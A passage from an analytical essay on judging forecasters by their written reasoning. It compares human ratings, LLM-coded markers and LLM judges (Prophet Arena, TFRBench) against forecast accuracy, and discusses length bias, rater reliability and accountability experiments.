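For single forecasts, the human ratings tracked accuracy better than the markers did, and over a wider range. Within the lowest third of ratings, the average forecast's rank rose by 0.07 of the full scale, the same as for the markers. It rose by another 0.03 within the middle third and 0.03 within the top third, compared with about 0.01 in each for the markers. These ratings distinguished good forecasts from better ones, at least slightly, which neither the markers nor the ratings from the tournament's raters did well.

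Several things changed between the two studies, so it is hard to know which helped. The tournament's tips were rationales their writers had flagged as useful, and they averaged 133 words, compared with 60 for the tournament as a whole. If the worst rationales never became tips, the raters had fewer easy cases. That can't be the main reason, though, because the markers did better on the tips than on the tournament's rationales overall.

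The wording of the task may have mattered more. To judge whether a rationale helps with their own forecast, readers have to think about what will happen. Readers who only check whether it follows a checklist can rate it highly for covering key players, norms and wildcards, even if it teaches them nothing about the outcome.

Karvetski and colleagues do not say whether the Team Dynamics raters saw the forecasts as well as the rationales. If they did, they could have marked down unusual numbers without using the reasoning, as GPT-4o may have done. Hiding the forecasts might not have prevented this, because people explaining a forecast of a quantity often mention the current figure and say how far it is likely to move.

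The advantage of .19 over .16 is statistically clear, but with only 24 questions behind it, another set could easily reverse it.

The ratings predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts better than the markers did, but were clearly worse at predicting which forecasters were accurate. This is odd, since both scores for a forecaster are averages over the same rationales. Raters may have responded both to whether a rationale contained something useful about the particular question and to how the person generally writes. Averaging over ten or more rationales cancels much of the first influence and keeps the second. If the style raters like is mostly a matter of length, the average rating will be a mediocre guide to skill. Markers for habits such as ignoring past cases would suffer less from averaging, because those habits recur from question to question and go with poor forecasting.

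### What raters reward

Both groups of raters tended to rate longer texts higher. In the tournament, the average rating correlated at .62 with the square root of a rationale's word count. The square root gives extra words less weight as a text grows, so going from 100 to 225 words has the same effect as going from 225 to 400.

A rationale two standard deviations longer than average on this scale has a predicted rating 2 × 0.62 = 1.24 standard deviations above average. If ratings follow a bell curve, that is higher than roughly 89% of rationales. In the same sample, length correlated with the accuracy of a single forecast at −.03, so the longer rationale's forecast is predicted to be 0.06 standard deviations less accurate, which is practically no difference.

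Padding a rationale would not necessarily raise its rating by the full 1.24, because long texts usually contain more facts and arguments, and raters may have been rewarding those. But length had the largest weight of any feature even in a regression that included all fifty markers, so the raters seem to have given some credit for length itself, or for something that accompanies it and that the markers don't measure.

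An organiser could correct the ratings for length with almost no effort. The three correlations above imply that, among rationales of equal length, the ratings would correlate with accuracy at about .11 instead of .07. This is an improvement, but still only half the correlation the markers achieved.

Raters also favoured factual content. Their ratings correlated at .64 with the marker Fact Based, which GPT-4o gives to rationales made up mostly of verifiable statements. Fact-based rationales do tend to come with better forecasts, but once the regression controls for length and the other markers, Fact Based has little weight in predicting accuracy, despite its large weight in predicting ratings.

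Extreme Confidence, by contrast, has the largest weight of any feature in predicting accuracy, and the weight is negative, but it hardly affected the ratings. Raters didn't mark writers down for treating an outcome as nearly certain. Part of the reason may again be that GPT-4o had the forecast itself, such as 2% or 98%, while the raters had only the wording.

Raters generally knew which features were good and which were bad. Across all the features, the correlations with ratings agreed fairly well with the correlations with accuracy (*r* = .45). But raters misjudged how much each feature matters. When Karvetski and colleagues compared the regression weights for ratings with those for accuracy, the two sets were almost unrelated (*r* = .06).

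These preferences extend beyond one group of raters and beyond CHAMPS KNOW. A model fitted to the tournament's ratings predicted the helpfulness ratings in Team Dynamics at .54, even though the raters, questions and instructions were all different.

Schwartz and colleagues calculated how often readers changed their forecasts after reading and rating one of the tournament's tips, and whether the changed forecasts were more accurate. A tip's average rating correlated at .45 with how often readers changed their forecasts, but at .01 with whether the change was an improvement. A tip's length correlated at .59 with its average rating, .24 with how often readers changed their forecasts, and .02 with improvement.

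The figure of .01 is probably too low, because for many tips the measure of improvement depends on one reader changing one forecast. A statistical model based on the tips' wording predicted improvement at .21 on 500 tips with more than three forecast changes each, so improvement wasn't pure chance. Tips that improved forecasts had more negations, such as "no" and "unlikely", and more conjunctions, such as "though" and "whereas". This fits the earlier finding that good forecasters weigh conflicting considerations. Tips with high ratings had more numbers, quotations, parentheses and references to news articles. Those features make a text look well researched, and raters apparently took them as a sign of quality.

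### Why detail persuades

One explanation for this is the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named in a 1983 paper reporting a series of experiments. In the best known, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

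In another of their experiments, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though its scenario required an invasion in addition to the suspension. The invasion gave a reason for suspending relations, which made the scenario easier to believe.

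Each uncertain step added to a rationale lowers the probability that the whole account is correct. Suppose a rationale describes five steps leading to an outcome, each with an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. Every step sounds likely, but the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An equally likely sixth step adds detail but lowers that chance to 26%. A grader who rewards detail will prefer the six-step version, even though it is less likely to come true.

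The multiplication applies only to events that must happen for the forecast to be right. It doesn't apply to facts about the present, such as the date of the last missile test, or to separate reasons for the same conclusion, any one of which might be enough. The outcome may also come about by a route the writer never mentions, so its total probability can be well above 33%. A careful grader would therefore check what role each detail plays in the argument, but the raters' strong preference for length suggests that many didn't.

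Confidence misleads readers in a similar way. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from more than 280 experts over about two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts who explained events through one big idea were more confident and less accurate than those who drew on many. The experts whom the media consulted most also tended to be more overconfident than less prominent ones. Journalists could hear how well an expert told a story but seldom had a record of the expert's past forecasts. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), which reviews research on how groups try to identify their best members, likewise reports that people often mistake confidence and talkativeness for expertise.

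Tetlock's experts spoke publicly under their own names, whereas the tournament's raters read anonymous text. Anonymity hides a forecaster's reputation from graders, but they can still notice a confident tone.

### How many graders it takes

Individual raters disagreed a lot. Among pairs of tournament raters who rated at least 100 of the same rationales, the average Cohen's kappa was .24 on the five-point scale, and their ratings correlated at .33. Even when Karvetski and colleagues reduced the scale to "above 3" and "3 or below", two raters agreed only 69% of the time, with a kappa of .12. GPT-4o and Gemini agreed 82% of the time on a two-point scale, with a kappa of .56, but deciding whether a text showed a specific pattern, as they did, is easier than judging its overall usefulness, as the human raters did.

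Averaging solves much of this problem. If two raters' scores correlate at *r*, a standard formula in testing gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters, meaning how closely it would match the average from another panel of the same size:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = .33 and eleven raters, the average rating has a reliability of about .84. The average ratings in the tournament were therefore fairly reliable, even though individual ratings weren't, assuming that the pairs of raters with many rationales in common were typical. Unreliable ratings thus explain little of the weak link with accuracy. An unlimited number of similar raters would have raised the correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts from .07 to only about .08. Averaging wouldn't remove a preference for long texts that most raters share, because it only removes errors that differ from one rater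 to the next.

Intelligence agencies face the same problem, because their managers must judge reports before anyone knows whether they are right. In 2004, after the 11 September 2001 attacks and the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress passed a law requiring better analytic standards. The resulting directive, ICD 203, appeared in 2007 and has contained nine "tradecraft" standards since its 2015 update (National Intelligence University, 2024). They include describing the quality of sources, explaining uncertainty, analysing alternatives and arguing clearly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) turned the standards into a rating scale. According to *The ODNI rating scale issues abound* (van Gelder, 2019), two raters are supposed to agree on an evaluation of each report, which a third then checks.

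*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can apply this scale consistently. The researchers recruited fifteen people with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience of marking essays. The group trained for two hours, discussing sample reports until they agreed on how to apply the criteria, and then each person scored the same 64 reports over four days. The researchers left out one standard, on consistency with earlier analyses, because it didn't apply.

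They measured agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares how much ratings differ between reports with how much they differ between raters. By a common convention, values below .40 are poor and those from .60 to .74 are good.

| Number of raters averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | .366 |
| 2 | .498 |
| 3 | .608 |
| 6 | .768 |
| 15 | .897 |

Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters, and they expect real reports to be harder to rate than the ones in their study. A single trained rater with a detailed rubric was hardly more consistent than a tournament forecaster with a ten-item checklist, although the two studies measured agreement somewhat differently.

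The choice of criteria mattered about as much as the number of raters. One criterion asks for effective visual information "where appropriate", and the raters couldn't agree on how to apply it. Dropping it raised the reliability of a three-rater panel from .608 to .759, nearly as much as doubling the panel to six. If the budget for graders is limited, it probably makes sense to fix the rubric before adding raters.

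### Were the intelligence ratings checked against outcomes?

The 64 reports came from CREATE, a programme to improve group reasoning run by IARPA, the agency behind the forecasting tournament. Users of an online platform at the University of Melbourne wrote reports on invented intelligence problems, commented on each other's work and rated it from 0 to 100. The report with the highest average rating became the template for the team's final answer. If users preferred long reports or confident prose, that could therefore have shaped the team's answer as well as its score.

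Marcoci and colleagues did not compare their ratings with outcomes. The problems were hypothetical, so no later event could show whether a report was right. They treat the link between good reports and accurate predictions as a separate question, to study once raters can apply the standards consistently.

One of the standards is titled "Makes accurate judgments and assessments", but the raters could not know which judgments were accurate. They gave no points for an unclear judgment, one for a conditional judgment, and two for an unconditional one. A clear, unconditional judgment is easier to check later but no more likely to be correct. A writer who wants both points also has a reason to drop a condition that matters.

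The standards themselves haven't been tested this way either. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that the standards came from the common sense of prominent insiders, whose authority replaced systematic testing. They also suggest that some recommended practices could make analysis worse. Researchers have at least compared the tournament ratings with what happened, though those ratings might seem to be much weaker evidence of good reasoning than a formal review by trained assessors.

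### The case for expert graders

Neither large set of ratings shows how well subject experts could do, because the raters were forecasters, many of them experienced, who rated rationales on whatever questions came up. A non-expert can see that a rationale cites a figure for a country's uranium stockpile, but an expert may also know that the figure is out of date or that its source has a history of exaggerating. The Fact Based marker has the same weakness as a non-expert rater, since a statement qualifies if it has verifiable details, even if nobody verifies them.

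Experts can also check the model behind a forecast. If a forecaster extrapolates a trend in battery prices, an engineer may know of a physical limit that will stop it. If a rationale multiplies five probabilities, a specialist may notice that two of the steps are the same. Even a well-organised rationale can contain such errors of content. Long-range questions often depend on technical assumptions, so an expert's checks could be more useful for them than ratings from ten more general readers.

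In their review of earlier research, Marcoci and colleagues note that experts' qualifications, years of experience and publications are poor guides to the reliability of their judgments. Experts in a field may also share its assumptions, and averaging their ratings would preserve a shared mistake, just as it preserved the forecasters' preference for length. An expert who already has a view about the outcome may grade a rationale by whether it agrees with that view.

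Human ratings can be useful even where the markers are better, because the two only partly overlap. The published correlations allow a rough estimate of how closely the best weighted combination of the two would have tracked accuracy. In the tournament, adding the ratings to the markers would have gained nothing for single forecasts, but would have raised the correlation for forecasters from .50 to about .55. For single forecasts in Team Dynamics, the combination would have reached about .22, compared with .19 for the ratings alone. These estimates are slightly too high because the weights are chosen after the results are known.

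If forecasters who mostly reward length and facts can add this much, experts who check the facts might add more. Testing this would be fairly cheap. An organiser could give rationales on technical questions that have already resolved to specialists who don't know the outcomes, then compare their ratings with those of general forecasters. The specialists would need to see the forecaster's probability for only some of the rationales, so that the test could separate their judgement of the argument from their own opinion of the answer.

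## Experiments that change the reasoning and measure the forecasts

The markers and the human ratings both correlate with accuracy, but good rationales and good forecasts could occur together without either causing the other. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted forecasters' accuracy, and people with these traits probably write better explanations too. If general ability correlates at .7 with both a forecaster's average grade and their accuracy, and nothing else connects the two, then grades and accuracy will correlate at .7 × .7 = .49, close to the .51 that Karvetski and colleagues found for their markers. In that case, a course that improved everyone's rationales would not change their forecasts.

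An organiser who only wants to pick good forecasters could accept this, as long as the forecasters wrote without a grade in mind. Once forecasters know what earns a high grade, they can change their writing without getting better at forecasting. To find out what happens then, researchers have to change the reasoning through incentives, teaching or instructions, and measure whether the forecasts improve.

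### Judging forecasters by their reasoning

The Good Judgment Project ran an experiment of this kind in the last season of its tournament, from August 2014 to June 2015. The 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions and revise their forecasts until each question resolved. The project randomly assigned them to be judged by the accuracy of their forecasts (*outcome accountability*), by the quality of their reasoning (*process accountability*), or by both in equal parts. Everyone in these three groups first took a 90-minute online course in the ten-item CHAMPS KNOW checklist.

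Forecasters judged by their reasoning received a process score from 0 to 100. Half of the score came from other forecasters' ratings of the rationales each forecaster had marked as their own best. These rationales were the "tips" from the previous section, and their ratings were barely related to the accuracy of individual forecasts. The project adjusted the ratings for how harsh or lenient each rater was.

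The other half of the process score measured behaviour. The project had searched three earlier seasons for habits associated with accuracy, and it rewarded four of them: forecasting more often on each question, including more links in rationales, clicking on more news stories, and marking more rationales as worth sharing. Forecasters knew roughly how this half worked but not which habits counted.

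A fourth group received no feedback on reasoning or accuracy. The project recruited its members separately through media coverage rather than assigning them at random, set fewer entry requirements for them and gave them no training.

| Judged by | Feedback during the season | Randomly assigned? | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy scores as questions resolved | Yes | .28 |
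| Both | Accuracy scores and monthly process scores | Yes | .30 |
| Reasoning | Monthly process scores and examples of good rationales | Yes | .33 |
| Neither | None | No | .41 |

The scores in the table use the original form of the Brier score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and so runs from 0 to 2, twice the range used so far. The group judged by reasoning scored 0.05 worse than the group judged by accuracy, a difference of 0.23 standard deviations, which is too large to attribute to chance. A forecaster would score that much worse on a yes-or-no question by answering about 16 percentage points away from the true probability. The group judged by both reasoning and accuracy also did clearly better than the group judged by reasoning alone.

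The researchers had expected reasoning-based judging to help forecasters at first, because a checklist protects beginners from common errors, and to hurt them later. They found only the later disadvantage. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but those judged by accuracy were more accurate on later ones. The groups' average forecasts also diverged over the life of each question.

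Over the whole season, the gap between the two groups was smaller for individual forecasters than for the groups' average forecasts. A forecaster judged by reasoning scored about 0.018 worse than one judged by accuracy, and when measured by the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The average Brier score of a group's members equals the score of their average forecast plus a term for how much their forecasts vary. If the average forecast was 0.05 worse but the members were only 0.018 worse, the forecasts of people judged by reasoning must have varied less. Perhaps writing for the same checklist made them think more alike, which would be a drawback for an organiser who wants to combine many forecasts. But the two figures come from different statistical models, so they are only weak evidence that the forecasts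 varied less.

### Better grades without better forecasts

The experiment's supplement, *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*, gives an example of a correlation that holds within every group but can still mislead anyone who acts on it. When submitting a forecast, people ticked which of the ten checklist concepts they had used, 1.6 on average. In all three groups, people who ticked more concepts were more accurate, to about the same extent. Each additional concept per explanation was associated with an improvement of 0.040 in the standardised Brier score.

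At the same level of checklist use, forecasters judged by reasoning did worse than those judged by accuracy by 0.098, even though the preceding result alone would suggest that rewarding people for using the checklist makes them more accurate. To make up the difference, forecasters judged by reasoning would have had to use about two and a half more concepts per explanation, which is more than the average forecaster used in total.

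The incentive raised readers' ratings of their rationales by 0.17 points on the five-point scale, relative to those of forecasters judged by accuracy. Adjusting for the length of the texts and the number of concepts used reduced this advantage to 0.01 points, so these forecasters earned higher ratings mostly by writing more and applying more of the checklist. Across individual forecasters, ratings correlated at .27 with accuracy. The ratings could therefore help an organiser find better forecasters, even though trying to earn higher ratings did not improve accuracy.

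The experiment doesn't prove that grading the reasoning made the forecasts worse, because the two groups also got different feedback. Forecasters judged by accuracy received new scores about three times a month. Those judged by reasoning learned how questions had resolved but got no breakdown of their accuracy until the season ended. The first group could therefore notice, for example, that its 80% forecasts were coming true only 60% of the time, and correct for it. This kind of learning should produce a gap that grows over the season.

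Some forecasters may also have been confused about the rules. The sample letter in *Supplementary Examples and Analyses* to people judged by their reasoning begins by saying they will be judged on the accuracy of their forecasts, then explains how the project will score their process. If the project actually sent that sentence, some forecasters may have tried to satisfy both standards, and a cleaner experiment might have found a larger gap. Forecasters also worked without seeing their ratings for the first three months, when the project sent them highly rated examples instead.

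For questions about 2050, the bigger limitation is that the experiment shows judging people by their reasoning is worse than judging them by outcomes, which isn't an option for 2050. The realistic alternative is not judging forecasters at all. The group judged by reasoning looks much better than the fourth group, which wasn't judged (.33 against .41), but this comparison, unlike the first, lacked random assignment. Training probably doesn't explain the difference, since trained and untrained forecasters who were both judged by accuracy had almost identical group scores (.28 and .27). The way the project recruited the fourth group could explain it.

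*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation that Tetlock advised, found in experiments that making people answer for their judgments generally didn't help on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made performance worse, although certain types of accountability helped in some contexts. Many questions about 2050 are both, which gives some reason for caution about expecting accountability to improve long-range forecasts.

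### What readers gained

Grading the reasoning did produce rationales that readers were more likely to act on. The supplement illustrates this with a question about whether anyone would officially announce a no-fly zone over part of Syria before March 2015. One forecaster put the probability at 15% and wrote a long rationale listing military, economic and political obstacles. A reader on the other platform rated the rationale 4 out of 5, credited it with changing their mind, and lowered their own forecast from 30% to 15%. Nobody announced a no-fly zone, so the reader's Brier score (on the 0 to 1 scale) improved from 0.09 to about 0.02.

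Readers changed their forecasts after 10.6% of viewings when the writer was judged by reasoning, 9.9% when the writer was judged by both reasoning and accuracy, and 8.2% when the writer was judged by accuracy. In all three cases, about 85% of the changes were improvements, and the average improvement was about the same size. Readers therefore benefited more from writers judged by reasoning because they changed their forecasts more often. Per thousand viewings, rationales from these writers led to about 90 changes for the better and 16 for the worse, compared with 70 and 12 from writers judged by accuracy.

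Some of these improvements would probably have happened anyway, since readers were revising earlier forecasts when more was known. But the groups were randomly assigned, so the difference between them is good evidence that people write more persuasively when others will grade their reasoning. Judging rationales by how much they move a reader can be misleading, though, because the writers who moved readers most often were also the least accurate of the three groups.

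Judging forecasters on both accuracy and reasoning may be a sensible compromise. Forecasters judged on both were individually about as accurate as those judged on accuracy alone, and their rationales were nearly as persuasive as those of forecasters judged only on reasoning. An organiser would need some questions that resolve soon to score accuracy, but could collect long-range forecasts from the same people.

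### Teaching people to reason about probabilities

An organiser can teach good reasoning instead of rewarding it. Throughout the four-season tournament, the Good Judgment Project randomly gave some forecasters a short course in probabilistic reasoning, which covered base rates, averaging several estimates, updating on new evidence and common biases. During that time, the course grew into CHAMPS KNOW. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with no training.

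In the first two seasons, trained forecasters outperformed untrained ones by roughly half a standard deviation, a large effect for an hour of training. The lead fell to about 0.3 standard deviations in the third season. For the fourth, the paper reports a 7% improvement, but its printed averages show the trained group doing worse, presumably because of a misprint. Both groups spent about four hours a week on forecasting that season.

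The first season also included a course on scenarios, which resembled the training that intelligence analysts already received. It taught people to explore best and worst cases, identify the main causes and question their assumptions. Scenario training improved scores by 11%, compared with 10% for probability training. Probability training presumably led people to write rationales with more base rates, and scenario training to write ones with more scenarios, but their forecasts improved by about the same amount. Either both sets of habits help, or any serious course makes people take more care with the task. We can't tell which from this project, because the comparison group took no course.

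In the final season, Chang and colleagues also looked at which checklist items trained forecasters said they had used. Using comparison classes was associated with better accuracy, while conducting post-mortems and considering other perspectives were associated with worse accuracy. The post-mortems probably didn't cause the bad forecasts, because people usually conduct them after a forecast has gone wrong. They therefore tend to appear in the rationales of people who are already doing badly, and a rubric based on this correlation would penalise forecasters for learning from their mistakes.

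### Did the training change the markers?

Karvetski and colleagues used the same random assignment to test whether their markers respond when someone teaches people to reason differently. They compared 214 trained and 199 untrained forecasters who were new to the second, third or fourth season. The trained forecasters' rationales were nearly half as long again, averaging about 43 words compared with 29. After adjusting for length, five of the fifty markers were clearly higher:

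- Statistical Reasoning
- Statistical Causal Blend
- Best Practices
- News or Data Easily Accessible
- Fact Based

The course had taught much of this, so the markers evidently reflect what people learn and not just effort. Trained forecasters scored lower on Gut Based and Simplification Bias, but the differences were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of markers tested.

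Accuracy didn't improve. Trained forecasters averaged −0.12 standard deviations from the field, and untrained forecasters averaged −0.13. With groups of this size, the difference has a standard error of about 0.1, so the data are hard to reconcile with a true benefit much above 0.2. Chang and colleagues found a benefit more than twice that size in the first two seasons.

The two analyses cover different people, which may explain the conflict. Chang and colleagues included returning forecasters and counted only people who answered more than thirty questions in a season. Training might mainly help people who keep forecasting. It might also have affected who kept forecasting, in which case the remaining trained and untrained forecasters would no longer be comparable. The newcomers' results also depend mostly on the later seasons. In the second season, trained newcomers were ahead by 0.34 standard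 deviations, but the reported significance level implies a sample of only about seventy people, so this could be chance. In the third and fourth seasons, the differences were small.

If the training really had no effect on these newcomers, they may have learned to write about base rates without learning to use them well. A forecaster could write "Suspended talks rarely resume" after choosing 2% on instinct. Someone who finds eleven comparable cases, counts two resumptions and moves from 5% to 15% has used the base rate to make the forecast. GPT-4o might give both rationales a high score for Statistical Reasoning.

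The result may count less against the composite score than against the individual markers. Statistical Reasoning and Fact Based add little to predictions of accuracy once the other markers are included, and none of the markers with the largest weights clearly changed with training. The composite might therefore have correctly predicted little or no improvement. Karvetski and colleagues tested the markers one at a time and didn't report whether the composite score changed, so this is a guess. They suggest a dedicated experiment linking training, marker scores and accuracy.

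### Changing what a machine works from

Language models make such experiments easier because a researcher can give the same model the same question twice and change only the instructions or the information. Differences in ability then can't explain the result, as they might when comparing rationales from different models, since a more capable model may both write better explanations and forecast better.

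In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) built Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes questions from the prediction market Kalshi. They gave models of that year the question alone, with news sources, with market prices, or with both. News improved the average Brier score but made some forecasts worse. It seemed to add more useful context in politics than in sport and entertainment. Models that had market prices did only slightly better on average when they also had news, though the quality of their forecasts became more even.

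If a rubric has a criterion for evidence, a model with news articles in its prompt can cite them and will probably earn more points for its rationale, even if the market price it was given already reflects nearly everything in them. The citations would be accurate and relevant, but the articles would hardly improve the forecast.

The models were also more cautious than the market and rarely gave probabilities near 100%, even when the market did. A grader who penalises extreme confidence would approve of this caution. Yang and colleagues checked it only on propositions that turned out to be true, where any caution lowers accuracy, so their results don't show whether it was a mistake overall.

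Researchers can test reasoning instructions in the same way, by asking a model for a base rate or a counter-argument and comparing its forecasts with and without the request. The difficulty is that a useful instruction may move a forecast by only a few percentage points, and chance easily hides so small a gain. If an instruction corrects an error of size *d* on questions with a true probability of *p*, the number of independent questions needed for the gain to reach twice its standard error is

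*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

For events with a 30% chance of happening, detecting the correction of a 10-point error takes about 340 questions, and detecting the correction of a 5-point error takes about 1,340. Prophet Arena had 1,367 resolved events when Yang and colleagues analysed it, so even a benchmark of that size could fail to detect the benefit of an instruction that brought forecasts three points closer to the truth. A test with a hundred questions could rule out only large benefits.

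### Features that are easy to add

Length is the clearest example of something people can add to a rationale without forecasting better. Both the incentive and the training produced longer texts, but the added length didn't reliably come with better forecasts in either case. People can also apply more items from a checklist without forecasting better, at least when a grade depends on it. Base rates and factual detail are harder to classify. Training increased both, but analyses disagree about whether it also improved accuracy. Even if it did, scenario training worked equally well, which suggests that using base rates isn't the only way to improve accuracy.

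Other changes are more likely to be real improvements, but they are hard to see in a single rationale. Earlier analyses of the tournament found that training made forecasters less overconfident. A grader can notice a 98% forecast with weak reasons, but can confirm overconfidence only by checking many forecasts against outcomes. Trained forecasters in the first season also returned to each question more often, which accounted for part of their advantage. A grader can't tell from a first rationale how often its writer will return to the question.

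## Grading the rationales of machine forecasters

Language models will write a rationale for every forecast if prompted, so a benchmark of machine forecasters soon collects more text than people could read. Yang and colleagues, who built Prophet Arena, used another language model to grade the rationales. They also published each forecaster's Brier score, so readers can check whether the models with the best-graded reasoning also made the best forecasts.

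### Prophet Arena's rubric

Prophet Arena normally asks for a rationale of three sentences. For the grading, Yang and colleagues used a longer prompt that made each model set out its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, then scored the rationales from 1 to 5 on five criteria. To show it how to apply the scale, the researchers included an example that a human expert had assessed.

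The table gives the average scores of the highest-graded of the eleven entries, OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, and the lowest-graded, Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

| Criterion | What earns a 5 | GPT-5 (high) | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Every fact has a direct, authoritative source | 3.69 | 2.97 |
| Evidence | Nothing important is missing, and the most important evidence comes first | 3.66 | 2.88 |
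| Combination and weighting | Each piece of evidence has an explicit numerical weight, with a justification | 4.14 | 2.29 |
| Uncertainties and counterpoints | The rationale explores several specific uncertainties and quantifies their effect | 3.94 | 2.87 |
| Mapping to probabilities | A reader could derive every probability from the evidence and weights | 3.97 | 2.37 |
| Average | | 3.88 | 2.68 |

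This standard is much stricter than the one the tournament's raters applied to people. The 33-word rationale on the North Korea talks would score 1 for sources, because it cites none, and very low for weighting.

The prompt that Yang and colleagues print contains no outcomes, although they never state outright that the judge was blind to them. The judge did have the forecasts, which it needed for the last criterion, so some of its grades may reflect how plausible it found the forecasts, as with GPT-4o and the markers.

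### Do the best-graded models forecast best?

The Spearman correlation between the eleven entries' rankings by average grade and by Brier score is .89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is far higher than any correlation in the human data, but it is based on eleven data points, three of which are GPT-5 at different reasoning settings.

The correlation also depends heavily on three weak models, GPT-4o and the two Llama 4 models, which have the worst Brier scores and grades more than half a point below the rest. Without them, the correlation falls to .73. The remaining eight entries have Brier scores between .184 and .197, each with a margin of error of about .006, so chance could easily change their order. Such rankings are fragile. For the five models that Yang and colleagues feature in their main results, the correlation is .70 using Brier scores from all 1,367 events, but .90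 using scores from a sample of 100.

The researchers conclude that differences in forecasting performance come mainly from two of the criteria, "combination and weighting" and "mapping to probabilities", but their published averages support this for only one of them.

| Criterion | Correlation with Brier ranking, all eleven | Eight highest-graded |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | .77 | .40 |
| Evidence | .68 | .17 |
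| Combination and weighting | .92 | .81 |
| Uncertainties and counterpoints | .80 | .51 |
| Mapping to probabilities | .75 | .37 |
| Average grade | .89 | .73 |

Google's two Gemini 2.5 models, for example, got high grades for mapping but forecast less well than GPT-5 did at any setting. With only eight entries, even the difference between .81 and .37 could be due to chance. The data do show that Claude Sonnet 4 could tell the reasoning of the strongest models from that of the weakest, which is unsurprising given how much the models differ in general ability.

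### Could a judge have passed the human check without reading?

To check the judge, Yang and colleagues had people grade 170 of the predictions with the same rubric, without seeing which model had made each prediction or how the judge had scored it. The judge's scores differed from the human scores by 0.42 points on average, and on every criterion more than 94% were within one point. The researchers call this tight alignment.

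Whether it is depends on how much the human scores varied. Suppose that people gave a 4 to 60% of the rationales, a 3 to 28%, a 5 to 10% and a 2 to the remaining 2%. A judge that gave every rationale a 4 without reading it would differ from them by

0.28 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.42

points on average, and 98% of its scores would be within one point. Even the variance of the differences, 0.28, would be within the range that Yang and colleagues report for their judge (0.27 to 0.36). All their agreement figures are therefore compatible with a judge that can't tell one rationale from another.

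The real judge probably did better than a constant grade would, at least for combination and weighting, where the models' averages range from 2.29 to 4.14. If the 170 predictions came evenly from all eleven entries, and people's averages resembled the judge's, any constant grade would miss by at least 0.48 points on this criterion, compared with the judge's 0.43. For sources, the models' averages are much closer together and the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.22, so we can learn very little from the judge's gap of 0.43.

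A rank correlation or a weighted kappa would show how closely the machine's scores match the human ones. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and a judge that always gave a 4 would have a kappa of zero. The researchers should calculate either statistic separately for each model's rationales, because otherwise a judge could score well just by giving GPT-5's rationales higher grades than Llama's. They would also need to know how well two people agree with each other, since a machine is unlikely to agree with people much better than that.

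### Judges that have the right answer

Two other designs from 2026 show the judge the actual outcome. In *TFRBench*, Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026) had models continue numerical series, such as solar power output, taxi trips and share prices, and explain their forecasts. Gemini 3 Pro graded the explanations on four criteria: use of domain knowledge, correct identification of trends and cycles, relevance of outside events, and consistency between text and numbers. Its prompt included the actual future values and a reference explanation for comparison.

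The researchers used a team of language-model agents to produce the reference explanations. One agent wrote several explanations, and another turned each into a numerical forecast. An explanation could become a reference only if its forecast beat a simple rule that repeats the previous cycle. If none did, the agents received feedback and tried again, up to three times. This filter and a minimum consistency score eliminated 84% of the 103,660 candidates.

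The writing agent also had information about events in the forecast period. One reference explanation for solar power calls for a sharp drop on 7 and 8 April 2006 because of a tornado outbreak on those days. Ahamed and colleagues defend this on the grounds that an explanation without the tornadoes would wrongly treat the drop as noise. That makes sense for explaining the past, but a forecaster who didn't foresee the tornadoes hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. (In a test on 100 cases, giving models the future events barely improved their forecasts or their grades, so this may matter less in practice than in principle.)

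Selecting explanations by their results causes a different problem when agents forecast share prices. If enough agents predict next week's Amazon price and explain why, some will be right by luck, and the filter keeps their explanations. The judge then treats a lucky explanation as the ideal analysis.

Ahamed and colleagues report that models with higher grades made smaller errors, and take this as evidence that good reasoning drives accuracy. But one of the four grading criteria comes close to measuring accuracy itself. If one of four unrelated, equally variable criteria were accuracy, the average grade would correlate with accuracy at 1/√4 = .5, even though the other three would not help predict it. The marker score's correlation with the accuracy of human forecasters is about the same.

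A similar problem affects the agent that checked explanations during production. Its scores fall as forecast error rises, but its prompt included the error and specified which scores to give for which errors. The researchers nevertheless take this pattern as evidence that the agent can indicate a forecast's quality before the outcome is known.

The separate criteria are more informative. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 forecast Amazon's share price using news searches, its explanations averaged 4.99 out of 5 for domain knowledge but only 2.54 for getting the trend and cycles right. Someone grading them before the outcome was known could have seen the expertise but not the mistakes. Ahamed and colleagues also found that having a model explain its forecasts lowered its error on solar power by about 20% but raised its error on Amazon's share price from 0.715 to 1.114, where an error of 1 roughly matches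 that of the simple rule. They call this "narrative bias", meaning that the model produces made-up causes for movements that are mostly random.

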